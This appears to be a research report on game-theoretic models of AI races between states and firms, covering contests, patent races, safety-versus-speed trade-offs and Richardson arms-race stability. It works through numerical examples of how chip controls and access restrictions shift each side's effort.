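A state's best response first rises with its rival's effort and then falls, reaching zero when the rival's effort is at least V, the value of the prize. If V is 100, the best response is 16 to an effort of 4, 25 to an effort of 25, and 16 again to an effort of 64. Two identical states each spend V/4, here 25, so together they use up half the prize, although their chances of winning would be the same if each spent only 1.

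In *Log-Supermodular Contests*, Kirkegaard (2024) credits the economist Avinash Dixit with an explanation of this shape. Effort is a strategic complement for the favourite, the side more likely to win, and a substitute for the underdog. When the other side works harder, the favourite has a lead to defend, while the underdog gets less for each extra unit of effort. The two chances of winning add up to 1, so whatever raises one side's return to effort must lower the other's. Two states in a Tullock contest can therefore never both treat their efforts as complements, but they can in the a, b, d model.

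The effect of a restriction depends on which state it targets. Doubling a state's cost of effort changes its effort as much as halving its prize would. Suppose two equal states each spend 25 and chip controls double the cost for one of them. That state's effort falls to 11.1, and its rival's falls to 22.2 because the rival faces less competition. Doubling the first state's cost again lowers the efforts to 4 and 16. If the second restriction doubles the rival's cost instead, the two states have equal costs again and both spend 12.5, so the rival's effort falls by almost half and the first state's rises slightly.

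Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, also found that a favourite that can commit to its effort first chooses more than it would if both sides moved at the same time, while an underdog that can commit first chooses less. For example, if the favourite values the prize at 100 and the underdog values it at 50, they spend 22.2 and 11.1 when they move at the same time. If the favourite moves first, it spends 50 and the underdog spends nothing. If the underdog moves first, it spends 6.25 and the favourite responds with 18.75, which leaves both better off than moving at the same time. A state that expects to lose may therefore gain by showing early that its programme will be small.

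Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) found that favourites who moved first put in more effort than they would if both sides moved at the same time. Underdogs often chose their best response. Together, the players also spent a significantly larger share of the prize's value when one side could commit.

Kirkegaard shows that the pattern of favourites and underdogs holds for a large family of contests, provided that both sides turn effort into results in the same way. One side may face higher costs, but with enough effort it must be able to match the other's odds of doing well. Without this assumption, the favourite may no longer treat efforts as complements. This is a serious limitation for AI because one state may train its own models while another relies on stolen weights or distillation. Knowing which state is ahead would then not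 be enough to predict how each responds.

The Tullock contest also leaves out time, so it cannot represent a restriction whose main effect is delay. If two states have constant acquisition rates λ1 and λ2, the chance that state 1 succeeds first is λ1/(λ1 + λ2), which has the same form as the probability of winning a Tullock contest. The Tullock contest therefore describes a race in which only first place counts and neither state cares how long the race takes.

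### Races that end with the first success

Patent race models include time again but still have a single winner, the first company to succeed. That company receives the prize V, and the race ends. State 1's expected prize is Vλ1/(ρ + λ1 + λ2).

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes that companies pay for their research at the start. In that case, a faster rival raises a company's marginal value of effort only if the company's rate exceeds the rival's by more than ρ. Evenly matched companies do not meet this condition, so each responds to a faster rival by investing less. Loury concluded that each company's investment falls as the number of competitors grows.

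Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model so that most of the cost is a yearly expense that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. This change reverses Loury's conclusion, and companies invest more when rivals are faster or more numerous.

A company that pays its costs up front has spent the money whoever wins, and a faster rival makes it more likely that the money was wasted. If the company instead pays as it goes, its spending stops when the rival succeeds. The reversal can also be explained by the value of still being in the race, which a company gives up when it succeeds and takes the prize. A faster rival lowers that value, so winning now becomes relatively more attractive.

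The timing of payment can make a large difference to a state's response. Suppose the prize is 1 per year forever, the discount rate is 0.35, the background rate is zero, and k and c are both 1. When the rival's rate rises from 1 to 2, a state that pays up front lowers its effort from 0.82 to 0.71, while a state that pays the same cost every year until the race ends raises its effort from 1.74 to 2.00.

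A national AI programme has both kinds of cost. Most of the cost of a data centre comes at the start, while salaries and electricity are running costs. If the race ended with the first success, two governments with similar goals might respond in opposite directions because one owns its computing power and the other rents it.

But governments rarely stop when a rival succeeds. In the a, b, d model, state 1 keeps working until it has the capability itself, so its costs do not end when its rival succeeds. If it bore a running cost instead of an up-front one, its level of effort would change, but a faster rival would still raise that effort if b + d is greater than a and lower it if a is greater. The timing of costs affects the direction of the response only if one side's success ends the other's programme.

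### Leaders and laggards

Races with constant rates are memoryless, so no competitor can be ahead. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which companies have some distance to cover and can see each other's progress.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. Doraszelski explains that in such models, where effort is certain to produce progress, a side that falls even slightly behind drops out at once. The result is less extreme when progress is uncertain. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both companies step up their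 research if the follower catches up.

In these models, a restriction that widens the gap should therefore reduce both sides' effort, and one that holds back the leader should intensify the race. The result for favourites and underdogs is similar, but here the gap comes from past progress rather than differences in costs.

A laggard has more reason to continue if it can overtake the leader. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), companies compete hard while they are nearly level, but once one is far enough ahead, the others drop out. A follower can overtake if research passes through distinct steps, because it can jump ahead at the next one. It can also overtake if companies see each other's progress only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader responds. Secret government programmes fit the second case well, and their secrecy may keep a laggard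 in the race when it would otherwise have given up.

The evidence that leaders make more effort is weak. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model in a laboratory. Players who were level invested more as they neared the end, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more after making progress. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

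Doraszelski points to real cases in which the laggard fought back. In 1998 Celera Genomics began competing with the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome first. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work considerably in 1999. Celera started behind but completed a draft first, in 2000.

Doraszelski's own model, in which companies build up knowledge, can produce this behaviour because a company that already knows a lot can ease off. The follower therefore eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less early in the race if knowledge brings increasing returns. When a rival's knowledge grows, a company works harder if its own stock of knowledge is large enough, and eases off otherwise. In simulated races, however, these responses matter less than a company's tendency to ease off as its own knowledge grows.

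If this carries over to states, a state that loses access to foreign technology early, before it has learned much, would be more likely to back down when its rival advances. One that loses access after a decade of building its own models would be more likely to compete harder. The same chip control could therefore discourage one state and provoke another, or have opposite effects on the same state if imposed ten years apart.

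The results so far also assume that one side's research does not make the other's more productive. Müller and Upmann (2026) drop this assumption in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*. If two companies researching at once discover less than twice as much as one, a company that starts early gains an advantage and the other has little reason to follow. If their efforts reinforce each other strongly enough, the advantage of starting early disappears and both invest at the same time. Published AI research might make rivals' efforts reinforce each other in this way, and a restriction on sharing know-how would weaken that effect.

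### Military technology races

Patent races fit states poorly as a model, because no patent office stops the loser from using what it later develops. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) adapts the two-stage patent race to rival states and tests it on the US-Soviet missile race. The Soviet Union was first to test an intercontinental missile, in 1957, but the United States kept working until it had its own. In this report's notation, b + d was well above zero, so coming second was still worth a great deal.

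A state can also lose something that a company usually does not. A company that loses a patent race typically receives nothing, or a smaller prize, but a state left without an important weapon may be worse off than before the race began. Adding a left-behind loss to Loury's model changes its result. Suppose that the first state to succeed receives a per year for ever, the other loses d per year for ever, and both pay up front. A faster rival then raises state 1's marginal value of effort if:

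(a + d)(λ1 − λ2) + (d − a)ρ > 0

For evenly matched states the first term is zero, so their efforts are complements if d is greater than a and substitutes if d is less than a. Setting d to zero gives Loury's result. A state that fears defeat more than it values victory will work harder when an equally fast rival does, even if it pays all its costs at the start and second place is worthless.

We could learn only a little about frontier AI from evidence on the missile race, because neither side could obtain the other's missiles or depended on the other's suppliers. A state that is behind in AI but can count on downloading openly released models has less reason to respond to the leader's effort.

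### Which form fits which AI contest

A model in which the race ends with the first success fits an AI capability only if its first holder could stop others from acquiring it or make their versions useless. Some people expect this of a system that greatly speeds up AI research. For such a capability, the response to a rival's effort depends on how costs are paid, how far ahead each state is, and how d compares with a. Cyber capabilities have not fit this model so far, since open-weight models have matched closed ones within months.

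The a, b, d model is a better fit for a capability that others soon copy. The gain from being the sole holder is then brief, and what matters is mostly the difference between having the capability and being left behind. If b is close to a, even a small loss from being left behind makes the efforts complements. But easy copying also makes the response less important. In the example with b + d at 1.5, an increase in the rival's rate from 0.2 to 1 raises state 1's acquisition rate by about 6 per cent. If open releases give state 1 a background rate of 2 instead of 0.2, the same increase raises state 1's rate by only about 1 per cent. The separable model may be good enough for such capabilities.

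Competition for chips and skilled researchers is better modeled by something closer to the Tullock contest. *Strategy in Contests* (Konrad, 2007) surveys competition in which participants' efforts determine who gets which goods, with examples ranging from research to military conflict. States bidding for a fixed supply of chips are in a similar position, because the chips one state obtains are unavailable to its rivals.

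This kind of coupling can arise even if b + d equals a. Suppose that state 1's share of the chips is e1/(e1 + e2), and that its acquisition rate is 0.2 plus twice that share. The prize is 1 per year whatever the rival has, and the other values are as before. If the rival's effort rises from 0.30 to 0.60, state 1's best response rises from 0.41 to 0.49. The rival's extra effort takes chips away from state 1, which leaves state 1 further from success and makes each remaining chip worth more to it. State 1 begins to cut its effort only when the rival's effort is more than about 4.6 times its own.

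Much of this effort gains neither state anything, because if both double their bids, their shares and expected waits stay the same. The extra money goes to chip suppliers or researchers' salaries unless higher prices increase supply. A restriction that shuts one state out of the market would leave more chips for the other, which could then acquire the capability sooner while spending less. In the a, b, d model, by contrast, a restriction on state 1's rival leaves state 1's own supplies unchanged, so state 1 can acquire the capability sooner only by working harder.

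## Checking the assumptions against published AI race models

In the models so far, extra effort costs a state only its own money. In most published models of AI races, players instead gain speed by giving up safety, and an accident harms their rivals too. This shared danger affects how much effort each side makes and can also change how each responds to the other. Access restrictions barely appear in these models, so we usually have to infer their effect from the quantity they would change.

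### Games with two choices

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. One country wins the race and receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. Each has an even chance of winning if both choose the same strategy, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both incur a shared loss, H, for risks such as losing control of the system.

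A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected benefit and loses H. If the gain is larger than H, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If H is larger, there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both accelerate and one in which neither does. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.2. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if H is 1, but they could both hold back if H is 2 and each trusts the other to do the same.

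If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear H anyway, so accelerating too brings the benefit of 1.2 and adds no danger. A country therefore has more reason to accelerate when its rival does, which makes the two countries' efforts strategic complements. This result depends on the assumption that the first country to accelerate causes all of the danger. If the second added the same amount again, accelerating would be worth 1.2 − H to each country whatever its rival did.

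In a second version of the game, the countries choose again each round until one succeeds, earning smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Mutual restraint is then easier to sustain if success is probably far off and the baseline strategy yields higher returns before then. Abraham and colleagues mention export controls only as background. Their two countries are identical, so the model cannot represent a restriction on only one of them.

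Repetition has the opposite effect in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which analyzes a sequence of games. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation. Sabotage slows the other side down, as a restriction does, but it is the dominant choice in the basic game, so neither side's decision depends on what the other does.

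*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, though its chances are lower against a rival that races. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Losing control lowers every state's payoff by C, where winning safely is worth 1.

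The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part. It gives the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| C, the cost of losing control | States are level | Leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
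| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 20 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the table, a rival's decision to race sometimes makes a state race too, but never makes it pause. Efforts are complements in that sense, although a racing rival does not always increase the gain from racing. When C is 2 and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, racing adds about 0.08 to the laggard's expected payoff if the leader pauses and about 0.05 if the leader races, so the laggard races either way. The laggard would stop racing at a C of about 3.7 if the leader paused and about 16.8 if the leader raced. Between those values, it would race only if the leader did.

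The gap between the states partly reflects their computing power, so chip controls on the laggard would widen it. If C is 2, a wider gap rules out a mutual pause that might have held between equals, but if C is 5, it makes a mutual pause the only equilibrium. In many patent races, a competitor that is far behind gives up. Here states race by sacrificing safety instead of spending money, and a laggard's careless work does harm only if the laggard wins, so falling further behind makes it more willing to race.

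Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states now see losing control as more harmful than they did before. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit of winning.

### What two choices hide

A game with only two levels of effort can greatly exaggerate a state's response to its rival or miss it altogether. In the earlier example, where the sole-holder gain is 1 and b + d is 1.5, the state's best effort rises by about 8 per cent, from 0.710 to 0.769, when the rival's acquisition rate rises from 0.2 to 1. If the state could choose only between 0.5 and 1, it would double its effort from 0.5 to 1. If it could choose only between 0.5 and 0.9, it would choose 0.9 at both acquisition rates.

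The same problem affects restrictions. A modest chip control would either change nothing or reverse the state's choice, depending on how close the state was to switching. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player makes the same choice whatever the other does, so a state's behaviour would not show whether a faster rival had strengthened or weakened that state's incentive to race.

A model with only two choices may still describe some decisions well. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-choice model by arguing that governments choose between coarse policies. They also expect that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be best under some narrow conditions. Budgets for chips and researchers are easier to adjust gradually, so a model of acquisition effort needs to let states choose how much effort to make.

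### Choosing how much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model in which teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the best resulting performance is certain to win. Greater enmity between teams and more knowledge of a rival's progress both increase the danger.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model and applies it to two states. Each state has a given research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. More safety lowers its chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to its rival, where η measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. The parameter m measures how much a small lead improves a state's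 odds of winning.

If two states are evenly matched and know it, these payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. With m at 4 and η at 1, each chooses 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If the rival lowers its safety a little, a state's best response is to lower its own by half as much. Effort, measured as safety given up, is therefore a strategic complement.

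If one state is far enough ahead to win 80 per cent of the time, it chooses full safety while the laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.31, and the chance of disaster falls to about 14 per cent. This explains why information can raise or lower the danger, since states compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut back sharply on safety when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is less dangerous when both states' capabilities are public than when each knows only its own, except when small leads are decisive.

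The paper gives the first atomic bomb as an example of effort based on a mistaken belief. The United States did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. The model does not include access restrictions, but restrictions that cut contact between researchers could leave each government less sure of the other's progress. One government might then work harder than the other's actual progress justifies.

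Timing matters more in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The laggard waits until it catches up if enmity is moderate or it is far behind. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes risks to win, which may push the leader to take more risks too. Holding back a capable and hostile laggard could therefore be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

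Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total danger. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version if each attempt to do so carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, they can both wait until the laggard catches up and then deploy a weaker version. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would remove the equilibrium in which they wait. A model in which danger limits effort therefore has to allow for states working faster when the danger falls.

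### Results for competing firms

Several of the most recent models are about AI companies. In the paper on prizes and shared hazard, Gan assumes that each laboratory puts a share of its computing power into research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a basic value, B, and one also wins a commercial prize, Π. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize.

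Suppose N laboratories are moving at similar speeds and one slows down a little. Its rivals also slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. The reason is that one laboratory's restraint raises its rivals' chances of winning. They now have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down. But when each has only a small chance of winning, a better chance can also make extra speed more effective, which encourages them to go faster.

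With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so their efforts are always complements near equal speeds. The threshold rises to 3 with three laboratories and 15 with five. Gan's main example has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly 3, so a very small slowdown by one has almost no effect on the others. A larger slowdown does affect them. If one laboratory cuts its research share from 50 to 5 per cent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 44 per cent.

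The size of the danger does not appear in this condition, but it strongly affects the level of effort. In Gan's example, full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and three competing laboratories each count only a third of the danger that their own research adds. They put 50 per cent of their computing power into research. They would choose 3.1 per cent if each counted all of the danger it added, and 0.33 per cent if speed did not affect who won the prize. Most of the effort therefore arises only when laboratories both discount the danger and can improve their chance of winning by going faster.

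The logic could carry over to states, though Gan leaves out foreign competitors. Between two similar states, efforts would be complements. With three or more, whether they are complements would depend on how bad it is to lose. If winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 1, Π is 3 and B is 1, which puts three states exactly on the threshold. If losing is worth only 0.5, the ratio of Π to B rises to 7, and when one state slows down, the other two do too. A greater fear of being left behind therefore pushes efforts towards being complements, as in the a, b, d model.

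In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their development speed at any time, so each can respond to what the other has already done. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, while the firms can go faster, up to a speed of 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

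The result depends on a measure of danger called the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but keeping pace with safety is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium but racing whatever happens is not. Between these limits, both are equilibria. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm should therefore race if it expects its rival to race, and keep pace with safety if it expects its rival to do so.

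If β rises to 1.5, the lower limit falls to 0.25, so restraint becomes possible at a lower level of danger. This happens because a rival's progress does more harm, so the firms gain less from advancing together. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a leader near the safety limit waits for it. An observer who saw only the follower's speed might wrongly conclude that the leader's restraint had failed.

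Secrecy makes restraint harder because, if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, one can build up a lead before the other reacts. With g at 0.5, a one-year delay allows a hidden lead equal to six months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, joint pacing may fail if the delay is too long. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments may find restraint easier than firms do because they would count losses beyond company profits. But both firms in the model have the same maximum speed and pay nothing for development, so the model leaves out most of what an access restriction would change.

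Progress can also become public through a warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn others or stay silent, after which a rival decides whether to speed up. A warning makes rushing less attractive because it proves that the danger is real, but it also makes catching up more valuable because it suggests that the laboratory is technically advanced.

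Suppose the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the other laboratory is advanced and 2 if it is not, and loses 5 either way, including the extra risk. The rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 37.5 per cent. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival tries to catch up, so they stay silent more often, and the rival has to allow for this when it hears a warning. If the lead were too large to close, learning of it would discourage the rival instead.

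Ding cites OpenAI as a real case of a company responding to news of progress. It started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding cannot tell whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos Preview model had a similar effect on competitors.

A restriction could itself give states this kind of news. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, other governments learned that American officials considered the models important enough to control, and they may have wanted such models more as a result.

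### A follower that learns from the leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, much of the follower's progress comes from what leaks from the leader, so an access restriction can be modelled as a cut in this leakage. In the main example, leakage closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap between them each month, and it slows as the gap shrinks.

The follower does not choose its research effort in the model, but we can calculate how much more effort would offset a restriction. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, halving the leakage lengthens the time needed to catch up with a halted leader from 12 months to about 16. The follower would have to increase its own research by about 61 per cent to get back to 12 months, and if it increased its research by more than that, the restriction would backfire. The model cannot show whether the follower would want to do this, because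 it leaves out the cost of research and what the follower gains from catching up.

In another part of the paper, each country does have a choice, to pause or to advance secretly. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both advance, 3.2 if it advances alone and 0.6 if it pauses alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Abraham and colleagues, but a rival's advance has the opposite effect on the incentive to advance. It reduces the gain from advancing from 0.7 to 0.4, so efforts are substitutes. A restriction that lowered what one country gets from advancing by 0.5 would lead it to pause if it expected its rival to advance, but not if it expected its rival to pause.

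The result runs in the opposite direction because of how Gan assumes the danger adds up. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do, so the second country to advance adds twice as much danger as the first. If the chance with both advancing were 30 per cent, a country would gain 0.7 from advancing whether or not its rival advanced, so its incentive would not depend on its rival. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent when both advanced, a country would gain 1.0 from advancing against a rival that also advanced, and efforts would be complements.

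The a, b, d model can include shared danger in the same way. In the separable case, where a and b + d both equal 1, the state's best effort is 0.671. If each unit of effort also adds danger that lowers the state's payoff by 0.2, its best effort falls to 0.58. If its rival then speeds up and is likely to build the dangerous system anyway, the state's own work may add less danger than before. With a reduction of only 0.1 per unit, its best effort rises to 0.62. If the rival's speeding up instead means that two rushed programmes make each other more dangerous, the reduction might grow to 0.3 per unit, and the state's best effort falls to 0.54.

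A model of state competition must therefore assume how danger combines, with little evidence to guide the choice. A capability may also carry little shared danger. A state that acquires a tool for finding software flaws endangers its rivals but not necessarily itself, and the left-behind loss already covers that kind of harm.

In Gan's game, imperfect information about a rival may also be enough for restraint. At the start of the pause, a country has no reason to advance secretly if its rival has a 32 per cent chance of finding out in time to respond. However, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance would close the gap faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years. The monitoring needed for deterrence eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, which happens after 18.9 months in the example.

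### Promising not to exploit a lead

A state could reduce its rival's effort without restricting access by making it less frightening to fall behind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry mainly that a frightened adversary might start a preventive war, but they note that fear could also lead other governments to develop AI more recklessly.

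In the a, b, d model, a credible promise lowers the rival's left-behind loss, d. Suppose the rival has a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 1, and the United States has an acquisition rate of 1. The rival's best effort is then 0.769. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the promise will hold and remove the loss completely, d falls to 0.5 and its best effort to 0.671. If it fully believes the promise, d falls to 0 and its best effort to 0.538. Its effort also changes from a complement to American effort to a substitute for it, so a faster American programme would lead it to do less. The promise may lower American effort too, because a state that gives up some uses of a lead has a smaller sole-holder gain.

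Such a promise is hard to make believable. A state that secretly intends to exploit its lead could promise restraint and break its word once it has the lead. Public commitments help only if the penalty for breaking them would exceed the gains from exploitation, and penalties that seem large today might seem small to a state with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Leaders and their aims also change, so a rival that trusts the current government may not trust the next one.

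For these reasons, Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make exploitation difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Some of the technical measures depend on technology that does not yet exist. But a promise does not have to remove all doubt, because a rival needs less reassurance if it is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will achieve one, or whether it would last.

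Restrictions could undermine such a promise. A government that suddenly cuts off foreign users gives them a reason to think it will use a lead against them. Even if the restriction slows a rival's progress, it may raise the d that the rival expects and so increase the rival's effort.

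## Solving for equilibrium, with worked numbers

In the earlier examples, we found a state's best effort against a rival whose acquisition rate was known. In a real contest, each state's rate depends on the other's, so we have to solve for both together.

### Two conditions at once

With the a, b, d payoffs, both states are making their best responses when marginal cost equals marginal benefit for each:

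c1e1 = k1[(b + d)/(ρ + λ1)² + (a − b − d)/(ρ + λ1 + λ2)²]

c2e2 = k2[(b + d)/(ρ + λ2)² + (a − b − d)/(ρ + λ1 + λ2)²]

Each state's rate is λ̄ plus k times its effort, so there are two equations and two unknowns. There is no simple formula for the solution, but a spreadsheet can find it by starting with a guess for one state's effort, calculating the other's best response, then the first state's best response to that, and repeating until the numbers stop changing.

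In the case where being the sole holder is worth most, a = 2, b = 0.5 and d = 0. As before, k and c are 1, λ̄ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.35. Without restrictions, each state's equilibrium effort is 0.674. A chip control might halve k for state 2 only. If state 1 stayed at 0.674, state 2's best effort would then be 0.599. State 1's best response to that is 0.755, which lowers state 2's to 0.585. State 1 then moves to 0.757 and state 2 to 0.584, which is the new equilibrium.

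These rounds are steps in a calculation and do not describe a history, because each state still chooses only once.

The table gives the equilibrium for three sets of payoffs, before and after the restriction on state 2.

| Payoffs | k for state 2 | State 1: effort | State 1: rate | State 2: effort | State 2: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (a = 1, b = 1, d = 0) | 1 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.671 | 0.871 |
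| | 0.5 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.652 | 0.526 |
| Complements (a = 1, b = 0.5, d = 1) | 1 | 0.768 | 0.968 | 0.768 | 0.968 |
| | 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.949 | 0.779 | 0.590 |
| Substitutes (a = 2, b = 0.5, d = 0) | 1 | 0.674 | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.874 |
| | 0.5 | 0.757 | 0.957 | 0.584 | 0.492 |

With independent payoffs, state 1 does not respond, and state 2's expected wait grows by nine months, as in the one-state model.

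With complements, state 1 slows down even though it faces no restriction. It works partly to avoid being left behind, and a slower rival makes that less likely. Its expected wait grows by only about a week, while state 2's grows by eight months. State 2's effort rises slightly, from 0.768 to 0.779, because its productivity is lower. Its response to state 1's slowdown reduces that rise very slightly.

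With substitutes, state 1 raises its effort by 12 per cent, because its rival will now probably arrive later and state 1 can expect longer as sole holder, a position worth 2 per year. It can expect the capability about five weeks sooner. State 2 reduces its effort, and its expected wait grows by almost eleven months. About eleven days of that delay come from state 1's extra effort, and the rest from the restriction.

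In all three cases, the restriction's direct effect on its target is much larger than its indirect effect through the rival. The separable model therefore loses little accuracy here in predicting how long state 2 has to wait. The coupling matters more for predicting what state 1 does.

### Richardson's arms race

An equilibrium is useful as a prediction only if the states would return to it after a small disturbance. The standard approach to this question comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later research on his equations.

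Richardson described two countries with levels of arms x and y. In notation that avoids the letters already in use here, the levels change over time as follows:

dx/dt = m1y − n1x + g1

dy/dt = m2x − n2y + g2

Each country builds faster the more arms its rival has (m), slows as its own arms become a burden (n), and has a constant grievance or goodwill towards the other (g). The first country stops changing its level when x = (m1/n1)y + g1/n1. The fraction m1/n1 is its response slope, the amount by which it eventually raises its own arms for each extra unit on the other side. The race settles if the product of the two slopes is below one:

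(m1/n1)(m2/n2) < 1

Suppose each country wants one unit of arms plus half of what its rival has. Starting from nothing, they move to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settle at 2. If each wants one unit plus one and a half times what its rival has, they move to 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and never stop. A state's slope is the amount it adds for each unit its rival adds. If one state raises its effort by one unit for some outside reason, the other responds by its slope, the first responds to that, and so on. When the product of the slopes is below one, the first state's total increase is 1/(1 − product). That is 1.33 units when both slopes are 0.5 and 5.3 units when both are 0.9.

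Richardson applied the model to the years before 1914, when the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, repeats the calculation. If the two alliances were alike, m exceeded n by about 0.73 per year, which makes the race unstable. The fit is very close, but it rests on four data points. Smith adds that pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, could have produced the same exponential growth without any reaction to the rival. Later studies found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

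For a model of AI acquisition, the stability condition is more useful than the historical fit. Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The states in the a, b, d model do think, and their response slopes follow from their payoffs. Differentiating state 1's condition gives its slope:

−2k1k2(a − b − d)/S³ ÷ [c1 + 2k1²(b + d)/R³ + 2k1²(a − b − d)/S³]

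Here R is ρ + λ1 and S is ρ + λ1 + λ2. At the unrestricted equilibria in the table, the slope is zero for independent payoffs, 0.04 for complements and −0.17 for substitutes. The products are therefore 0, 0.001 and 0.03, so far below one that a shock to one state's effort dies out almost at once.

### When reactions are slow or rivals are many

Slow reactions can destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assume that both countries act on information that is out of date by a fixed amount of time. If this delay exceeds a threshold, the levels swing more and more widely around the equilibrium. Faria and Martynyuk also correct an earlier result that put the threshold three times too high.

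For two identical countries, their formula reduces to π/(2(m + n)), and the race settles only if the delay is shorter than this. If n is 1 per year and m is 0.5 per year, the limit is about 12.6 months. A government that plans data centres years ahead could easily have a longer delay. But the formula assumes that each country is as slow to notice its own level as its rival's. If each knew its own level immediately and had old information only about the other, this race would settle however long the delay.

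Extra participants can also destabilise a race. Smith notes that a race among three countries may be unstable even if every pair would be stable. Suppose each country raises its effort by 0.6 for each extra unit by any one rival. For a pair, the product of the slopes is 0.36, which is below 1, so the race is stable. With three countries, if all of them raise effort by one unit, each responds by adding another 1.2, so effort keeps growing. With the example's slopes of 0.04, the race would remain stable with a third or fourth state, but it might not in a model with stronger responses.

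### Checking for other equilibria

The slope test is local, so it shows that the states would return to an equilibrium after a small deviation from it, but not whether another equilibrium exists.

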